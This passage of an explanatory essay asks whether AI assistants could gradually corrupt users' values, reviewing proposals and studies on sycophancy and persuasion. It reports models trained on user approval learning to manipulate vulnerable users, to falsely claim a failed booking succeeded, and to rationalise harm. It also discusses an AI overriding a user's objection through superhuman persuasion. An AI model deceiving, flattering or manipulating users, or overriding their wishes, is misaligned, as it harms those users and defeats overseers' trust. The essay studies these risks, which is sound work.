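People's values can drift a long way through changes that each seem acceptable, like Gandhi's as he takes one pill after another. If the teacher accepts any change that preserves 99 per cent of her values, only about 37 per cent may be left after a hundred changes, even if the AI never deceives her.

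The commenter who proposed the hunter-gatherer test feared the same drift in a whole society that an AI helps to shape, and thought it would be astonishing if the process could settle in only one way. Once it settles, nobody living there will ask the AI to change the result, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that things have gone well.

One precaution is to judge the total change as well as the latest step. The assistant could keep a detailed record of what the teacher was like when she bought it, and ask what her earlier self would think of her now. This would catch the drift, but it would also have stopped the bigot from changing. To decide which generation to trust, the commenter suggested asking human-like judges who are slightly more intelligent and know everything that both generations know. Such judges could recognise that the later people were right because they had learned something.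 The commenter didn't rely on these judges for wireheaders, who can be very clever and still be wrong.

What people ask an AI to do first also matters. Another forum writer imagined a superintelligent messiah whose followers would have cared about animal suffering if they had thought about it, but they ask him for bliss first and never think about it. A critic replied that people who can still stop or redirect their AI are in a much better position than people who can't, and that they should first use it to make the world stable enough for careful thought. An AI that cares could recommend this order, but a corrigible one would have to let people refuse.

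### Repairing the damage later

An AI that can't be sure of preventing corruption might still be able to undo it. Dai proposed a way to do this a few days before his post on the two neglected problems.

Dai would give ultimate authority to idealised people in a familiar, safe and supportive environment. These could be detailed computer simulations of people's brains, living together in a virtual world where they would not have to face strange situations before they were ready and no outside AI could manipulate them. Running such simulations would take far more computing power than an early AI would have, so Dai would make the idealised people's conclusions the AI's final goal and advise it to learn from actual people in the meantime as a means to that goal. If the actual people become corrupt, the AI may still grow powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised people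 would have concluded.

The advantage over ordinary corrigibility is that the assistant's final goal doesn't change when its teacher does. The assistant may follow her corrupted wishes for years, but it has a reason to stop eventually.

Shah at first thought he would trust real people in a situation more than idealised people thinking about it from a distance. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he volunteered to undergo it. Christiano answered that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their judgement, and Shah accepted this. But idealised people might still realise that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result, or favour themselves over the real people they are supposed to represent.

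Dai thought that if people began with an ordinary corrigible AI and switched to the hybrid design later, the new AI would probably not reverse any corruption that had already happened. For example, if the idealised teacher is based on a scan of the woman taken after she has dropped her friends, the teacher may see nothing to repair.

Even with a good record of the teacher's old values, the AI would still have to restore them. Dai suggested that a powerful AI could do this by superhuman persuasion or some other method. The teacher is content and would object, so the AI, which first changed her values by accident, would be changing them again deliberately and over her objection. That may be justified, as it would be for Elsa if the cult had drugged her. Whether it is justified for the teacher depends on the standard of corruption, which people could not agree on.

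### Removing the motive to influence people

Developers can also build an AI that gains nothing by changing people. This approach doesn't require the AI to recognise corruption, or even to care about it.

Suppose the teacher rates an evening with friends at 6 and an evening with a new game at 5, but would rate the game at 9 once she had played it. An AI that adds up her ratings over two evenings gets 6 + 6 = 12 for friends and 5 + 9 = 14 for the game, so it recommends the game. As with Bob, a short enough horizon removes the incentive to change her tastes, so an AI that scores one evening at a time recommends friends. But that AI would also never suggest dull exercises that would cure her bad back in a month.

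A path-specific objective lets the AI plan further ahead. An action can raise her ratings by giving her something she already likes or by changing what she likes, and the objective counts only the first path. The AI scores both evenings by the preferences she would have had without its influence. The game then scores 5 + 5 = 10 and friends still score 12, so the AI recommends friends and can still plan her exercises. This objective is close to the natural shifts reward of Carroll and colleagues and has the same drawbacks. The AI has to estimate what she would have been like without it, and it has no reason to encourage changes she would welcome, such as learning to love the piano.

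Another approach is to limit the AI's power so that it is less able to influence anyone. The critic of the messiah story suggested confining an AI to a narrow field or reducing how hard it optimises, and the story's author came to think this more workable. But the author found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible and was superhuman at engineering but not at persuasion. A company that accepted such limits would also sell a weaker product than its competitors.

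A path-specific objective removes the AI's reason to change the teacher's preferences on purpose, but the AI could still change them by accident. Suppose she would rate another game at 7 from the start, and playing it would slowly make her cruel. Over two evenings, the game would score 14 and seeing friends would score 12. The AI would recommend the game because the objective doesn't count its effect on her preferences. Developers could penalise any change in her preferences, but that would also penalise the piano. Penalising only harmful changes would still require the AI to recognise corruption.

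## What current AI systems show

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would avoid corrupting people's values. But AI systems have become much more capable in the last few years, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to them every week. If more intelligent AIs are less likely to corrupt values by accident, newer systems should distort their users' values less than older ones.

To check this properly, researchers would have to follow people like the retired teacher for years, compare them with similar people who had no AI assistant, and agree on which changes were for the worse. Studies so far have measured what is easier to observe, such as whether users let an AI make their moral judgements, how far one conversation shifts an opinion, and how readily a model flatters people.

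### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Both lead authors were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns, rather than reading individual conversations themselves.

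The ratings cover three risks. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. The risk to value judgements is the closest to value corruption. A conversation counts as severe on this measure if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate frequencies:

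| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe risk to value judgements is rare, occurring in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, but a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

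In one common pattern, a user describes trouble with a partner and asks who is in the wrong. Claude calls the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and tells the user to leave, without helping them work out what they value in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom objected to them. Anthropic concludes that Claude wasn't pushing people in a particular direction. Users gave up their own judgement voluntarily, and Claude went along with it, like an assistant that equates serving the retired teacher with carrying out her requests.

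These figures describe the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements. They warn that finding none does not show that none occurred, because people can take years to notice such a change and may not tell the AI when they do. The method would have missed the retired teacher, because she was content.

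The ratings are also approximate. In a check against human labels, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The study also covers only one company's assistant, so other assistants could do better or worse.

### A rise that is hard to interpret

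Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

A better model could cause such a rise without treating anyone worse, although the rise seems to be the opposite of what CyberByte's reasoning implies. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple errors and 20, or 2 per cent, carry a risk to the user. If a new model makes fewer errors and the complaints fall to 100, the total falls to 600, and the same 20 conversations make up 3.3 per cent of it.

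Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and several others, including that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude or that different people may have begun to rate it. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the risk also increased within the riskiest topics. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause. The data therefore can't show that newer models were more harmful, but they give no sign that newer models solved the problem.

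### Training on approval

Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs kept approving, so the ratings didn't help identify problems that users hadn't noticed.

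This matters because developers use people's approval to train models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of what could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that almost never behaved harmfully because of its safety training. They then repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

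In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent did so, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

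Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, the assistant's travel-booking tool failed, and the assistant had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it learned to talk them out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

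Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often that happens in commercial products.

A milder version did happen about six months later. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting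 sycophancy.

Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns when it released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own Model Spec, which already had a rule against flattery.

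Developers usually train on more than raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into taking over a user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model rated highest. Selecting those answers didn't change the rate of bad answers much. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but on this evidence ordinary preference training doesn't reliably correct the fault.

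### Recognising the harm and doing it anyway

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to pairs of users who were identical except that one was easily led and the other independent. This comes close to directly testing whether a model can understand that it is influencing someone badly and still do so.

The model's reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive or manipulate them for that supposed purpose. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it usually either refused to continue or admitted adapting its answers to the person. When they asked it to justify a harmful answer afterwards, it reliably argued that the answer was harmless.

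A few of these examples fit the description "it knows but doesn't care", but most look more like a person talking himself into something. The original model gave good advice in the same situations, so it had the necessary knowledge, but after training its written reasoning supported whatever had earned approval. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. But if it does so even partly, premises 2 and 3 are less separate than they look, because training that gives an AI a bad motive may also make it worse at recognising the harm.

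Claude Opus 4.5 rated the 1.5 million conversations, about 60 per cent of which were with a close relative, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The more hopeful implication is that Claude models could often recognise a worrying conversation when asked to, including conversations in which another Claude model had gone along with the user. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rater had written definitions and could see the whole conversation, while the assistant was answering one message at a time. But this difference suggests that having an assistant review its conversations with a person from time to time could help. Anthropic says that its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop gradually.

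The remedy is limited because the judge that Williams and colleagues used could detect open encouragement of drug use but was much less reliable when the harm was subtle. None of the assistant's replies to the retired teacher would look bad on its own, and even a reviewer with the complete record would have to decide whether her change was for the worse.

### What a conversation does to moral judgement

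Studies of real conversations can't establish that an AI caused a change, so some researchers have run controlled experiments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

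The chatbot shifted people's judgments in both directions. Among the 26 people who had judged some acts leniently and returned after two weeks, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among 47 people, ratings of acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

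The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time, so the change may not be due to the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further checks rule this out, but the comparison with the neutral chatbot isn't enough to do so, because the acts discussed with it had average ratings near the middle to begin with. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, mainly because people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is weaker evidence than asking them directly whether they noticed it.

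The phrase "moral values" in the paper's title may also be too strong. Someone can change her mind about one manager and still care about fairness as much as before, and participants' views on how harshly to punish people did not change consistently. But it is worrying that the same chatbot could argue successfully for strictness or leniency, and that it chose a side based on the person's first rating, regardless of the merits of the case. Anyone who judges corruption by how a change came about would object to this, even if some of the new ratings were better.

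An AI can also affect people's moral judgement just by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied people in conflict with someone else. Those who dealt with a sycophantic AI rated themselves 2.1 points more in the right than those who dealt with a non-sycophantic one, and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. Another set of estimates showed smaller effects in the same direction, about 1.0 and 0.5 points. People also trusted the sycophantic AI's morals more and were more inclined to use it again.

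A man who has been unkind to his sister may ask an AI whether he was right, be told that he was, and become less likely to apologise. He thinks well of the AI afterwards. The results don't show whether such effects build up over months.

### How persuasive AI has become

An AI that answers moral doubts with the best argument it can find becomes more dangerous as its arguments become more convincing. A 2023 review found that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. By 2025, some studies suggested that chatbots could match or beat ordinary people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared leading models with experts.

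Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The elite debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated.

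| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

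The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

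These models changed people's opinions without the kind of argument Dai worried about, one so good that nobody could find the flaw in it. They made an average of 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, which is more than most people can check, even if each claim would be easy to check separately. A developer could reduce this effect by making an assistant write less, without giving it any understanding of value corruption. But the slower AI still changed opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as the coached debaters did.

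Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

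This test was larger and longer than the one by Teng and colleagues, and it makes lasting change after a single conversation look less likely. But the retired teacher talked to her assistant for two years, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it. The models also had instructions to persuade, and the participants' opinions on policy are not the same as their values. The experiment shows that AI's power to influence people has grown, but an aligned AI might choose not to use that power, or to use it only when someone asks for a debate.

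### Whether newer models flatter less

Early research suggested that greater ability might make sycophancy worse. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Anthropic now says sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared, though its summary of the Claude study includes no figures for the decline.

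If newer models do flatter people less, there are three possible reasons, and only the first supports CyberByte.

Newer models may better understand what flattery does to people. If so, they should also get better at things nobody trained them to do, such as noticing that a user has stopped mentioning her friends.

Developers may have trained models specifically against flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and its standing instructions to the model to steer it away from sycophancy. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. An improvement that follows such efforts may be due more to people noticing the fault than to the model's intelligence. It might also be limited to the kinds of flattery that developers thought to test.

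The tests may also have become less informative. Developers can replace an old test with one that newer models find easier, or a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere, as happened when Williams and colleagues added safe examples to their training data. To rule this out, researchers would have to give old and new models the same questions, none of which either had seen in training.

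The evidence shows most clearly that training and instructions greatly affect how an AI behaves. Williams and colleagues turned a well-behaved model into a harmful one in a few rounds of training, with no sign that it knew any less about drugs or therapy. A single OpenAI update changed how much GPT-4o flattered people, and the company reversed it within days. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four AI personas on questions where users push back against the answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6 per cent, a mildly sycophantic one with 44.7 per cent and a strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 per cent. A persona changes an AI's behaviour much more than its knowledge, so a difference in understanding can't easily explain gaps this large.

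These results don't rule out that understanding makes a difference. A good test would compare models that had the same training but differed in ability, and measure their effect on users over months. The closest evidence here comes from Williams and colleagues, who repeated some of their training on Gemma-2 models of different sizes. Harmful behaviour increased substantially even in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. But that model is small by current standards, and because the training rewarded harmful encouragement, the result is poor evidence of what a capable model would do by default.

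Less flattery doesn't necessarily mean less value corruption. In a dispute about a date, a model that keeps to the right answer under pressure is better than one that gives in. But if the retired teacher objects to an argument about what she owes strangers, an assistant that stands firm may be resisting her mistake or wearing down her values. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment had the task of disagreeing, so it didn't corrupt anyone by flattery. Anthropic also says that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users often hand over their judgement without being flattered.

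### How far this applies to a superintelligence

Some faults of current AI systems may come from limited ability. When a user asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative, Claude has only her side of the story and may have no information about how she has changed over the past year. A superintelligence that had talked with her for years might notice that she was becoming harsher towards everyone and gently point this out before she ended the relationship. If current models harm people mainly because they miss such things, judging a superintelligence by their record would make it seem more harmful than it would be.

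Faults that come from training on approval could get worse as models become more capable. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. They also trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory strengthens the incentive to influence people. Harm did not increase much compared with training over one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence either way.

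CyberByte could also fairly object that these models are the wrong test, because the question was about an *aligned* superintelligence. A model that encourages a drug user because he will give it a thumbs-up isn't aligned with him. OpenAI didn't want a model that flattered users, and it withdrew the GPT-4o update that did. That is a good reason not to treat the update as a refutation. But the update also shows that a developer can believe it has trained a helpful assistant and be wrong. OpenAI found out within days because the flattery was obvious to millions of people. If an assistant changed its users' values slowly and left them content, they might not complain.

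People can still check most of what present models say, such as whether a booking succeeded, but they could check much less of a superintelligence's moral reasoning. A superintelligence might also have little in common with today's language models, in which case we could not learn much about it from their faults or improvements.

The evidence applies much more directly to the years before a superintelligence exists. Weaker systems already make moral judgments about people's marriages, and their users include people with power over what comes next. Sharma and colleagues mention that some British MPs appear to use AI to help write their speeches.
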